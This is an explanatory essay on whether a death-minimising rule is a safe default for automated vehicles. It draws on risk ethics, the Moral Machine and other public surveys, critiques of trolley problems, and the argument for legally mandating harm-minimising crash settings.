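# Whether Counting Lives Is a Safe Default for Driverless Cars and Robots

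## What it means for a machine to count lives

A driverless car, or automated vehicle, chooses its speed and position many times a second, and many of those choices shift a small amount of risk from one person to another. Its designers therefore need to decide what it should do when every option puts someone at risk. One proposal is to estimate the harm each option would probably do to everyone involved, add it up, and choose the option with the smallest total. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which people ought to promote everyone's well-being as far as they can, and it applies to robots as readily as to cars. What the proposal involves is easier to see in ordinary driving than in a simple crash dilemma, with five people straight ahead and one to the side, where it can look too obvious to need defending.

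### Passing a cyclist

A car catches up with a cyclist on a two-way road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. If the first car barely pulls out, it may clip the cyclist. The further it pulls out, the more it risks a head-on collision. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented a similar case to 18 experts. In their version, the passenger has an important meeting to reach, solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, the cyclist is travelling at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and allowed some flexibility about the traffic rules. If a car were approaching in the opposite lane, putting safety first would be little help in deciding how far to pull out, because giving the cyclist more room would put the oncoming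 driver at greater risk.

Adding up expected harm does settle it. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that one in four collisions with the cyclist is fatal and that a head-on collision kills one person on average, counting both cars. Per billion overtakings, the three lines open to the car compare like this:

| Line taken | Collisions with the cyclist | Head-on collisions | Expected deaths |
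|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 40 | 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Middle | 12 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Wide | 4 | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

The middle line has the lowest total. Now fill the oncoming car with passengers, so that a head-on collision kills four people on average. The totals become 14, 15 and 49, and the car should pass close. The cyclist's own chance of dying has gone from 3 in a billion to 10 because of who happens to be sitting in somebody else's car. (Waiting behind the cyclist would probably beat all three lines on deaths alone, so a designer who wants the car to arrive has to put some price on delay as well.)

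*Utilitarian aggregation* ranks options by adding up the benefits and harms to everyone affected, with equal weight for each person. Its simplest form for machines is the *life-counting rule*, under which the machine chooses the option with the fewest expected deaths. *Expected harm* is a broader measure that multiplies the severity of each possible harm by its probability, then adds the results across outcomes and people. *Risk* is the corresponding figure for one person, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses the same definition of risk in its planning software.

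A sum of expected harms need not be a count of lives. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces a table from a patent that Google received in 2015. The car in the patent is stuck behind a truck that hides a traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The table multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability to get a penalty. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a penalty of 20,000 × 0.01% = 2, and hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a penalty of 100,000 × 0.001% = 1. The largest penalty is 50, more than seven times all the crash penalties combined, and it applies if the move interferes with a planned right turn. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples, but death is still one of several entries in such a table, and whoever sets the magnitudes decides how much it counts.

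### Equal weight, adding and multiplying

The totals in the cyclist table depend on three decisions that people often treat as one: each person's death counts the same, the deaths of different people are added together, and a possible death counts in proportion to its probability.

A designer can accept any one of these without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, listing equal consideration and aggregation separately, and notes that most pairs of claims are logically independent. For example, a carmaker that counted its own passenger's death double would still be adding up deaths, but would no longer be giving them equal weight.

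A planner can also give people equal weight without adding up their risks. It could find the person with the worst prospects under each option, then choose the option where those prospects are least bad. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes an algorithm of this type by the philosopher Derek Leben, which selects the act with the greatest minimum chance of survival. In the case of the cyclist and the full oncoming car, the cyclist faces a 10 in a billion chance of death on the close line, while nobody faces more than 3 in a billion on the middle line, so the algorithm keeps the car in the middle. Adding up the risks would instead move the car towards the cyclist. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes a penalty for large gaps between individuals' risks, to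 discourage driving that lowers the total by concentrating risk on a few people.

Multiplying harms by their probability is a further commitment, separate from adding them up across people. Someone crossing an empty road alone can weigh how likely an injury is against how bad it would be, with no one else's interests to consider. A planner could add up everyone's harms in the worst case and ignore how likely that case is.

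It matters which of the three someone objects to. A passenger who thinks the car owes its owner special care objects to equal weight. The cyclist, whose risk more than tripled when the other car filled up, has a complaint about adding.

### Ranking risks

Keeling writes out the standard model of choice under uncertainty for a car. The car should select the act that satisfies

$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\, u(x_i)$$

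Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available acts, such as swerving or staying on course, and $a$ is any one of them. The possible worlds $\omega_1$ to $\omega_n$ are ways things might turn out, exactly one of which is actual. In the simplest case there are two worlds, and a pedestrian steps into the road in only one of them. The car's credence $cr(\omega_i)$ is its degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that $\omega_i$ is the actual world. Doing $a$ in world $\omega_i$ leads to outcome $x_i$, and the number $u(x_i)$ is that outcome's moral value. For each act, the car multiplies value by credence in each world and adds the results. "Arg max" means that it takes the act with the largest total.

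The formula gives the life-counting rule if $u(x)$ is minus the number of deaths in $x$, but it doesn't require that choice. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about how a death came about, so $u$ could be lower for an outcome in which the car kills a pedestrian than for one in which it allows a pedestrian to die. A philosopher who rejects life-counting outright could therefore still use the formula. Any sum across people is part of $u$.

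Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, give an example that isolates the effect of multiplying deaths by their probability. If one option is sure to kill one person and the other is sure to kill two, a utilitarian chooses the first. Under the life-counting rule, a utilitarian also prefers a one-half chance that one person dies to a one-third chance that two people die, since the expected deaths are 0.5 (1 × 1/2) and about 0.67 (2 × 1/3). But the option with fewer expected deaths is more likely to kill somebody. It also gives one person a one-half chance of dying, while each person in the other option faces a one-third chance. A designer who cared most about the chance that nobody dies would choose the other option.

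Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives two more cases in which expected value rules out an attitude that many people find reasonable. One is caution about disasters. A cautious person may prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, but expected value rules this out because the first risk carries 0.001 expected deaths and the second only 0.0005. The other is fairness. Expected value favors exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death over exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01, because the first means 0.9 expected deaths and the second means 1.

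Hansson, like Krügel and Uhl, observes that a utilitarian can reject these verdicts. Believing that two deaths are worse than one is enough to rank those outcomes, but ranking gambles over outcomes requires a further principle, and expected value is only one candidate. Hansson mentions two others. One is to judge a decision by what actually happens, so that leaving a bridge unreinforced at a 50% risk of collapse was right if the bridge held. The other is the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst possible outcomes.

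A machine has to act before the results are in, so it can't choose by actual results. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of rational choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to it. Repetition strengthens the case for expected utility. If a fleet of cars faced Krügel and Uhl's choice 600 times, always taking the one-half chance of one death would kill about 300 people, and always taking the one-third chance of two deaths would kill about 400. Goodall makes the general point that once software encodes these choices, an imbalance in crash risk becomes an increase in actual crashes.

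Repetition doesn't resolve the fairness case, however, because the total can be low over many trips even if the same sort of person bears the 0.9 risk every time. Goodall, who favours risk sums, suggests adjusting them here so that the value the machine assigns to a person's life rises steeply as their death becomes more likely.

### A standard of rightness and a way of choosing

None of this shows that the car itself should count lives when it chooses. A *criterion of rightness* is an account of what makes an action right, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to answer critics who thought utilitarianism was unworkable.

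The critics had a point about practice. Someone who sits down to weigh whether to rescue a drowning man has in effect decided against it. Calculating is also an act, so a consistent calculator would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Utilitarians usually answered with rules of thumb, such as keeping promises and helping people in trouble, but the critics replied that somebody must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule. Bales thought the whole exchange rested on a confusion, because these difficulties affect a method of deciding, not the claim about what makes acts right.

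The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism quotes the founders of utilitarianism, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, all denying that people should run the calculation before every act. It compares the theory to physics, which governs the flight of a golf ball even though golfers need not work out the forces. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, no one seems ever to have defended utilitarianism as a procedure for everyday choices.

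A computer can finish the calculation before a human driver could react, and its designers can fix in advance how long it may calculate, which stops the regress. The other traditional reason for not calculating, that the calculator is likely to get it wrong, still applies. In the cyclist case with the full oncoming car, the close line led to only one fewer death per billion overtakings than the middle line, and any realistic error in the estimates would be far larger than that difference. If a fixed passing distance of a metre and a half led to fewer deaths over the life of a fleet than estimates made on the spot, a utilitarian would have to prefer the fixed distance.

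Keeling applies the distinction to crash algorithms, arguing that philosophers who write them have treated a theory of what matters as a set of instructions. The instructions depend on information a car will not have, such as how many people a collision will involve. They also assume explicit rules, but much driving software learns its behaviour from data. Keeling would use the theory to inform the car's designers and leave the car's decisions to other methods. The objection about missing information still has force, but the one about explicit rules looks weaker than it did in 2019, since *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner with a setting that minimises the collective risk of all road users.

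A utilitarian can consistently reject life-counting as a procedure, and someone who thinks that rights matter more than totals could accept it as a rough method that usually works well. The dispute over cars and robots is about the procedure. An imaginary case in which minimizing deaths is plainly wrong may refute life-counting as a criterion of right action, but it is evidence against the procedure only to the extent that machines will meet cases with the same troubling feature.

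### What a safe default requires

The life-counting rule appeals to designers because it can be stated in a line, treats everyone alike, and can be computed from quantities that a planner may already be estimating. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan write in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, "Everyone agrees that autonomous cars ought to save lives". Krügel and Uhl cite earlier surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths, at least for others to buy. Goodall adds that after a crash, investigators can trace a risk sum line by line and engineers can adjust the weights.

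A *safe default* is a rule that a machine falls back on when nothing more specific applies, and whose errors are tolerable across the situations the machine will actually meet. Life-counting fits the first half of that definition well. A fallback has to produce an answer every time, and Goodall argues that systems of strict rules may not. When the rules conflict, the car may stop, which is often dangerous on a fast road. Ranking the rules in strict order of priority creates a different problem. Goodall considers a proposal that the car should avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle altogether when it could have braked and accepted a mild bump. A sum of expected harms always yields a recommendation, and it takes into account how severe each collision would be.

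The second half of the test is harder. It does not require perfection, and a bizarre verdict matters little in a situation that no car will ever face. A small mistake in a common manoeuvre is more serious, because every car with the same software will repeat it. If "tolerable" meant only that the total number of deaths stays low, life-counting would pass almost by definition, at least wherever its estimates were sound, and the cyclist would have no valid complaint. The test therefore has to account for other failings, such as danger that repeatedly falls on the same kind of road user, or a death that the law would treat as a wrong done to the person who died.

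## What the Moral Machine and later surveys asked and left out

Researchers have run many surveys on whether people would accept a driverless car that counts lives. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed 1,928 Americans across six studies. The Moral Machine, a website launched the same year, collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. In both, people mostly wanted the car to save the larger number. But they were judging scenarios in which the car had two options and it was certain who would live and who would die under each.

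### Six surveys and the buyer's dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first study (182 people), a car had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. The same people then rated the most moral way to program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Only 67% expected manufacturers to build cars that way.

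The second study (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. With a single pedestrian in the road, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger. Approval rose with the number of people the car could save, and the preference was strong once there were at least five. The 23% figure is consistent with the life-counting rule, which favors neither choice when one person dies either way. The rule does conflict with the views of the quarter or so who refused to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians.

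The buyer's dilemma appeared in the third study, in which 259 people imagined themselves in the car with somebody else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised casualties. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures, so buyers were not put off by counting lives in itself.

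Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each person has a reason to ride in one that doesn't. Participants in the last two studies showed little support for solving it through legislation. In the fifth study (376 people), average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario, although participants were more willing to impose it on algorithms than on human drivers. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Requiring cars to minimise deaths could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the spread of cars that crash less often.

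Bonnefon and colleagues caution that their purchase figures reflect public feeling at the very start of a new issue and may not last. Answers can also depend on how the car is described. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) showed 406 people a series of descriptions of driverless cars that performed comparably well. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to use the car fell from 0.62 to 0.38 when the descriptions turned to crashes, and rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they turned positive. Asking buyers to imagine dying in the car is a very negative framing. The gap between 50 and 19 is therefore weak evidence of how many cars would sell, though it is good evidence that people want the car to protect them first.

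Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, doubt that there is a dilemma between the car people think moral and the car they would buy. They start from the trolley problem, the thought experiment behind all these surveys. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people would divert it. But most people also think it wrong to stop the trolley by pushing a large man into its path, and they think a parent may let it kill five strangers rather than divert it towards the parent's own four children. Furey and Hill conclude that ordinary morality already allows some partiality, so the two cars need not differ. They say the surveys present only the cases that bring out utilitarian intuitions.

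They are right that "moral" doesn't have to mean "fewest deaths". But the third study counts against their view, because people who imagined a family member in the car with them still called the sacrifice moral, even though they were reluctant to buy the car. The difference may be due to the numbers, since five strangers against four children is a narrow margin, while the third study set ten or twenty pedestrians against the people in one car.

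### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine was a game in which visitors saw two pictures of an unavoidable accident, one where the car stayed on course and one where it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

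Each group had between one and five characters, chosen from twenty that included a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the others tested gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each. The site also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

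This design let Awad and colleagues estimate how much each feature mattered, averaged over all the others. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They moderately preferred to spare people obeying the law, and weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

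This only partly supports the life-counting rule, because visitors wanted the car to count lives but not to count everyone equally. A system trained on their verdicts would learn both preferences. The preference for saving more people was widespread, though it was stronger in countries with individualistic cultures than in collectivist ones. Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, no preference reversed direction with age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

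Participants selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues describe the sample as probably close to the internet-connected, technically minded public that might adopt driverless cars first. They also concede that a car that identifies everyone and predicts every death with certainty is unrealistic, and say that they needed this assumption to keep the project manageable. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which used the same kind of dilemma, makes a similar admission and recommends studying more likely problems, such as how aggressively a car should drive in heavy traffic. A sample of 40 million makes sampling errors very small, but a larger one would not have helped here because everyone answered a question with the same things missing.

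### Seven differences between the surveys and the road

In the standard case, five people die if the car stays on course and one dies if it swerves, so under the life-counting rule the car should swerve. The table lists seven ways real driving differs from that case, with invented figures to show how each could affect the verdict.

| | In the surveys | On the road | Effect on the life count |
|---|---|---|---|
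| Options | Two | Many, including braking in lane | If braking leaves each of the five with a 10% chance of dying, it costs 0.5 expected deaths and beats swerving |
| Outcomes | Certain | Probable at best | If staying on course has a 15% chance of killing all five, it costs 0.75 expected deaths and beats swerving |
| Harm | Death or escape | Injuries of every severity | If the five would only break their legs, staying on course costs no deaths; a broader sum needs a price for a broken leg |
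| Fault | Absent, or a matter of who has the right to cross | Speeding, drink, distraction, a child running after a ball | None in a single crash, though many people would judge the case differently |
| Time | One decision, usually with no time limit | A new decision many times a second | A count made two seconds earlier would have slowed the car down |
| Perception | Perfect | Missed objects and false alarms | Swerving loses if the five people are probably not there |
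| Repetition | One crash | The same software in every car | The rule that saves most lives over a billion trips may forbid the act that looks best on one of them |

Perception errors can do the most damage, because a false detection may be what triggers the decision. Some cars on sale already intervene just before a crash, and Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* points out that these systems occasionally detect objects that don't exist and miss objects that do. Suppose a carmaker programs a car to swerve and kill one person whenever it detects five people it can't avoid by braking. Swerving saves a net four lives when the five are real but kills someone for nothing when they aren't, so with four false alarms for every real emergency, the routine kills as many people as it saves.

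That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because the emergencies are very rare. If a real one came up once in a billion kilometres and a false alarm once in a hundred million, the routine would kill ten people for every four it saved, and a utilitarian would leave it out. The routine fails because it treats every alarm as real. At those rates only one alarm in eleven is, so staying on course would cause about 0.45 expected deaths and swerving would cause one. A life count that included the detector's reliability would therefore keep the car in its lane.

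Awad told Inside Science that over millions or billions of ordinary situations, either more cyclists or more passengers will die, and called this the "statistical trolley problem". On this view, small adjustments of lane position involve the same kind of choice as the Moral Machine's stark dilemmas, so the surveys are more relevant than they look. But as cars apply a rule repeatedly, people can also learn it and change their behavior, an effect that counting lives in a single crash leaves out. Pedestrians who learned that cars always swerve away from groups might cross more boldly in groups, and buyers who learned that a new car might sacrifice them could keep their old one.

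### Surveys that relaxed the format

Several researchers have changed some of these features to see whether the answers change too. The simplest change is to let people decline to choose. Tolmeijer and colleagues gave participants eight dilemmas in which the car could continue towards pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers, and added a "no preference" button. Participants preferred swerving in 62.5% of cases and continuing in 18.6%, and pressed the button in the other 18.9%.

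The researchers also varied the numbers (one person or three on each side) and the colour of the car's traffic light. With more pedestrians than passengers and a red light, 81% of answers were for swerving, which is the right choice under the life-counting rule, and 4% were for continuing. With one pedestrian and three passengers, the car should continue under that rule, but people still favoured swerving, by 59% to 23% on a red light and 46% to 34% on a green one. In a regression on all the answers, the colour of the light had a slightly larger effect than a change from equal numbers to three against one.

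Some of these people may have been adding up expected harm. The dilemmas put the passengers in danger without specifying that they would die, so someone who trusted seatbelts and airbags could expect less total harm to three passengers than to one pedestrian. Responses to the traffic light are harder to explain this way, because its colour doesn't affect how badly anyone gets hurt. Tolmeijer and colleagues also gave half the participants a 15-second time limit, which made them slightly more likely to swerve. A driver has far less time than that in a crash.

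Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, objected to forced choices between kinds of people. A visitor to the Moral Machine who thought that age shouldn't matter couldn't say so, and had to choose between the child and the pensioner. When Bigman and Gray let participants say that the car should treat both groups equally, most did, and wanted it to ignore gender, age and status. This removes much of the conflict between public opinion and the principle of equal weight. But participants who chose equal treatment didn't necessarily want the car to count lives. They may have meant that each death adds one to the total, or that everyone should have the same chance of surviving, in which case the larger group would get no priority.

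Meder and colleagues (2019) did not assume that outcomes were certain. They distinguished risk, where the probabilities of a collision are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues' summary, moral preferences varied more under risk than under uncertainty, and people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that produced the most well-being. This is an alternative default to counting lives, and a utilitarian might adopt it too, because a car that brakes in a straight line is easier to control and for others to predict. But if people prefer it even where it does more expected harm, those practical advantages can't be their only reason.

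*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) is the most systematic work on graded harm. In four experiments, participants programmed their own car for a moment when five pedestrians step out in a tunnel. The car could drive into the wall, endangering the participant, or carry on into the pedestrians. Participants saw each side's chance of serious injury or death. If the participant's risk is $d$ and each pedestrian's is $p$, the expected number of casualties is $d$ if the car hits the wall and $5p$ if it carries on, so hitting the wall minimizes expected harm whenever $5p > d$.

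In the first experiment (94 people), the two risks were always equal and rose from 10% to 90%. Participants became less willing to choose the wall as the risk went up, even though the sum favours it by five to one at every level. In the second (276 people), the risks varied independently, and people chose the wall more often when their own risk was low and the pedestrians' was high, as the formula predicts.

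In the third experiment (111 people), participants chose, for each level of risk to themselves, whether the car should always hit the wall, always hit the pedestrians, or hit the wall only when the pedestrians' risk exceeded a threshold they set. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it, so on average people were willing to accept a larger risk themselves to remove a smaller one from each of five others. This does not show that they traded risks at the utilitarian rate, which would put the threshold at a fifth of the driver's risk. The average also combines people who traded off risks with people who followed a fixed rule, because the researchers scored "always the wall" as a threshold of 0 and "always the pedestrians" as 100.

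De Melo and colleagues call hitting the wall "the utilitarian choice" throughout, which is misleading for one of the nine combinations of risk in the second experiment. When the driver faces a 90% risk and the pedestrians 10%, hitting the wall spares more people but causes more expected casualties (0.9) than carrying on (0.5).

The fourth experiment (200 people) is relevant to the buyer's dilemma. The driver's risk was always 90%. Before choosing, some participants read that 55% to 85% of people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and others read that 5% to 35% had. Those who believed that others sacrificed themselves were more likely to do the same, but even people in the second group often chose the wall. If real owners behave like this, the temptation to free-ride is weaker than the purchase ratings suggest, and a rule that many drivers already followed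 would be easier to sell than one that nobody had tried. All four experiments begin with a crash already under way, but Krügel and Uhl have since asked about choosing a position on the road in ordinary driving.

### Ethicists watching ordinary driving

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, moved further from the trolley problem by using scenes in which nobody dies. They recruited scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal and analysed the answers of 457. Each judged two everyday scenes, one with a mother who meets a yellow light while driving her child to school and the other with a man taking a cat to the vet. The researchers varied whether the driver was a good or a bad person, whether they obeyed traffic rules, and whether the trip ended in a minor collision. About half of the participants read the scenes as text, and the rest watched them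 as short computer-generated videos. Everyone rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

A second study showed 146 students the same type of scene on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much each factor changed the average rating. The students' figures are based on their personal ratings, but their estimates of what society would accept followed a similar pattern.

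| Comparison | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, immersive video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver over bad driver | 1.06 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| Keeping the rules over breaking them | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| No collision over collision | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

In text, the collision mattered more than anything else, and the ethicists rated rule-breakers higher than rule-keepers. On video, the effect of a collision shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.13 points. The effect reappeared among the students but was much smaller than that of the driver's character. Cecchini and colleagues suspect that their opening scenes, which showed an abusive parent and a man being cruel to a dog, overwhelmed what followed. The studies also differed in that each student rated fifteen clips and could compare them, while each ethicist saw only one version of each scene.

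The 0.13 is consistent with judging by consequences, if that means expected consequences. A driver who speeds up for a yellow light imposes the same expected harm whether or not a collision follows, which is a matter of luck. Someone who saw how the driver behaved and then disregarded the outcome would be judging by expected harm, much as a planner has to. The text readers marked drivers down by almost two points for a collision, which is harder to reconcile with judging by expected harm, unless they took the collision as a sign that the driving had been dangerous.

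The low stakes limit what these results imply about counting lives. The worst result in the school scene was a minor incident that made a child miss school, and people who care little about that may care a great deal about a death. The difference between text and video may not carry over to fatal cases either. Cecchini and colleagues cite virtual-reality experiments in which people still favoured larger groups over individuals, and another that found no difference between text, desktop video and immersive display in decisions about whom to sacrifice. The drivers in their own scenes were also human, whereas a driverless car has a driving style but no character for people to judge.

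The results are more informative for ordinary driving, which is nearly all driving. People judged how the driver behaved as well as what happened, and a count of expected deaths leaves out much of that behaviour. The ethicists in the sample divided almost evenly into consequentialists, deontologists (who stress duties and rules) and virtue ethicists, and no group gave significantly more weight than the others to the factor its theory favours. Cecchini and colleagues take this as a sign that designers could build on shared judgements. Perhaps they could for yellow lights, but agreement about whether a driver behaved acceptably doesn't settle how a planner should divide a risk between two people who are both behaving well.

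### Are trolley cases worth asking about?

Some critics would stop asking about crash dilemmas altogether. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2020) argues that these dilemmas are too contrived for practical use, are a poor way to make decisions about safety, and should not inform engineering or policy. *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (Anthony and De Freitas, 2019) says there is no evidence that human drivers are ever forced to choose instantly between two fatal outcomes. It adds that a car is unlikely to recognise anyone's profession, and that publicity for these studies may be making the public distrust the technology.

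The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) reports that engineers and lawyers in the field largely regard the trolley problem as a distraction at best. An engineer named Chatham, quoted in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016), said that his team's cars had never faced such a choice. He said that if one did, it would usually be because the software had made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and the answer would almost always be to brake. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Keeling describes, argues that such cases are likely to be rare because a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and one moving too fast to avoid the dilemma probably lacks the control to choose.

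Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often dilemmas occur, because drivers who die in crashes can't report them and survivors may not have noticed that they had a choice. That is a fair answer to the claim that there is no evidence. They also say that guidelines for dilemmas do not depend on how frequent the dilemmas are, but the critics have the stronger argument on this point. Whether the swerving routine described above saves lives or causes deaths depends on how common real emergencies are compared with false alarms, so a designer who wants a safe default has to consider frequency.

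The critics' argument counts against special instructions for choosing victims and against asking the public to rank athletes and executives. But it doesn't address how to share out risk, which comes up whenever a car overtakes a cyclist. Anthony and De Freitas allow that developers may teach cars to give priority to avoiding pedestrians over parked cars, but it is harder to rank a cyclist against an oncoming driver. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), a later paper by De Freitas and colleagues, discusses tests of everyday driving behaviour. Those tests would be far closer to what cars do, but whoever marks them has to decide how much room a cyclist should get and who should bear the added risk.

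Keeling defends trolley cases without disputing that they are rare. The argument from rarity assumes that a type of case is relevant only if cars will encounter it, and Keeling thinks this assumption is false. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts how many real gases behave. Similarly, an idealised dilemma might isolate one morally relevant feature and show that it makes a difference, and that feature could then matter on real roads, where many others are present.

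Keeling compares the original trolley case with that of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. The numbers are the same, but most people think the surgeon must not do it, so the amount of harm can't be all that matters. Keeling directs this at a remark by De Freitas and colleagues that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. But that claim is weaker than the one the surgeon case refutes, because an engineer can make avoiding harm the main goal of a braking system without believing that nothing else has moral weight.

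The analogy with gases also makes the trolley cases look more reliable than they are. Physicists can measure real gases, so they know roughly where the ideal gas law works, which is at low pressure, and where it fails, which is when a gas is close to turning into liquid. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a feature that matters in a tidy dilemma matters as much in a messy one. Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) argues against assuming that a factor makes the same difference wherever it appears. Keeling puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that real cases are radically different. That seems fair for the claim that a feature is relevant, but a planner also needs a measure of how much it matters. The gas law produces numbers, whereas the surgeon case doesn't show how much extra risk a car should accept to avoid being the one that kills.

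Keeling uses trolley cases only to value outcomes, the $u(x)$ in the formula for expected utility. The rest of the formula handles probabilities, which is his answer to the complaint that trolley cases ignore risk. De Melo and colleagues' first experiment casts some doubt on this separation, at least for anyone who relies on people's intuitions. Raising everyone's risk together changed participants' choices, which wouldn't have happened if they had valued the outcomes and then multiplied by the probabilities. They may have been reasoning badly about risk, in which case a designer should be wary of copying their answers in the risky cases, which are the ones a car will meet.

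A dilemma can expose something that a principle leaves out, as the surgeon case does, but it can't serve as an exam with known right answers. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers misunderstand the purpose of trolley-style problems when they use them to validate decision-making algorithms, though LaCroix accepts other uses of them in machine ethics. If a car matched the Moral Machine's verdicts every time, that would show only that its choices matched those of the website's visitors, who were never asked what a car should do if the five people might not be there.

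## The proposal to require every car to minimise deaths

Many of the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed wanted their own cars to protect them and other people's cars to save the most lives. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that governments should resolve this conflict by legally requiring every car to have the same crash setting, one that minimises harm. Their argument is probably the best anyone has made for life-counting as a default, because it doesn't require people to be utilitarians or even to care about strangers. They try to show that a selfish person who thought it through would vote for the rule.

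### Three people in two cars

The argument, as Hübner and White (2018) reconstruct it in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, starts by letting owners choose between two settings. One protects the car's occupants above all else, and the other minimises harm to everyone in the crash. Pan (2022) summarises Gogoll and Müller's example in a set of class slides, *Autonomous cars*. Three people are travelling in two cars, each person is equally likely to be in any seat, and one of the cars must take a fatal impact. If both cars minimise harm, the person riding alone dies. If both protect their own occupants, each car is equally likely to take the impact, and the expected number of deaths is 1.5 (half of one plus half of two). Each person's chance of dying is therefore 1/3 if all cars minimise harm and 1/2 if all cars protect their own occupants.

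People left to themselves would still not choose the better arrangement. Take one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna. Suppose that each car is equally likely to be the one that controls how the crash goes, and that any car Johanna rides in follows her setting. Her chance of dying is then:

| | Others minimise harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
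| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If Johanna alone is selfish, for example, she dies only when she is riding alone (1/3) and the other car has control (1/2), so her risk of death is 1/6. The selfish setting lowers her risk whatever the others do. The same is true for each of them, so everyone chooses it and everyone's risk is 1/2, when it could have been 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating but all do worse than if they had cooperated. Hübner and White add that people who are willing to die to save a larger group, but not to be exploited by those who aren't, would gradually switch to the selfish setting too.

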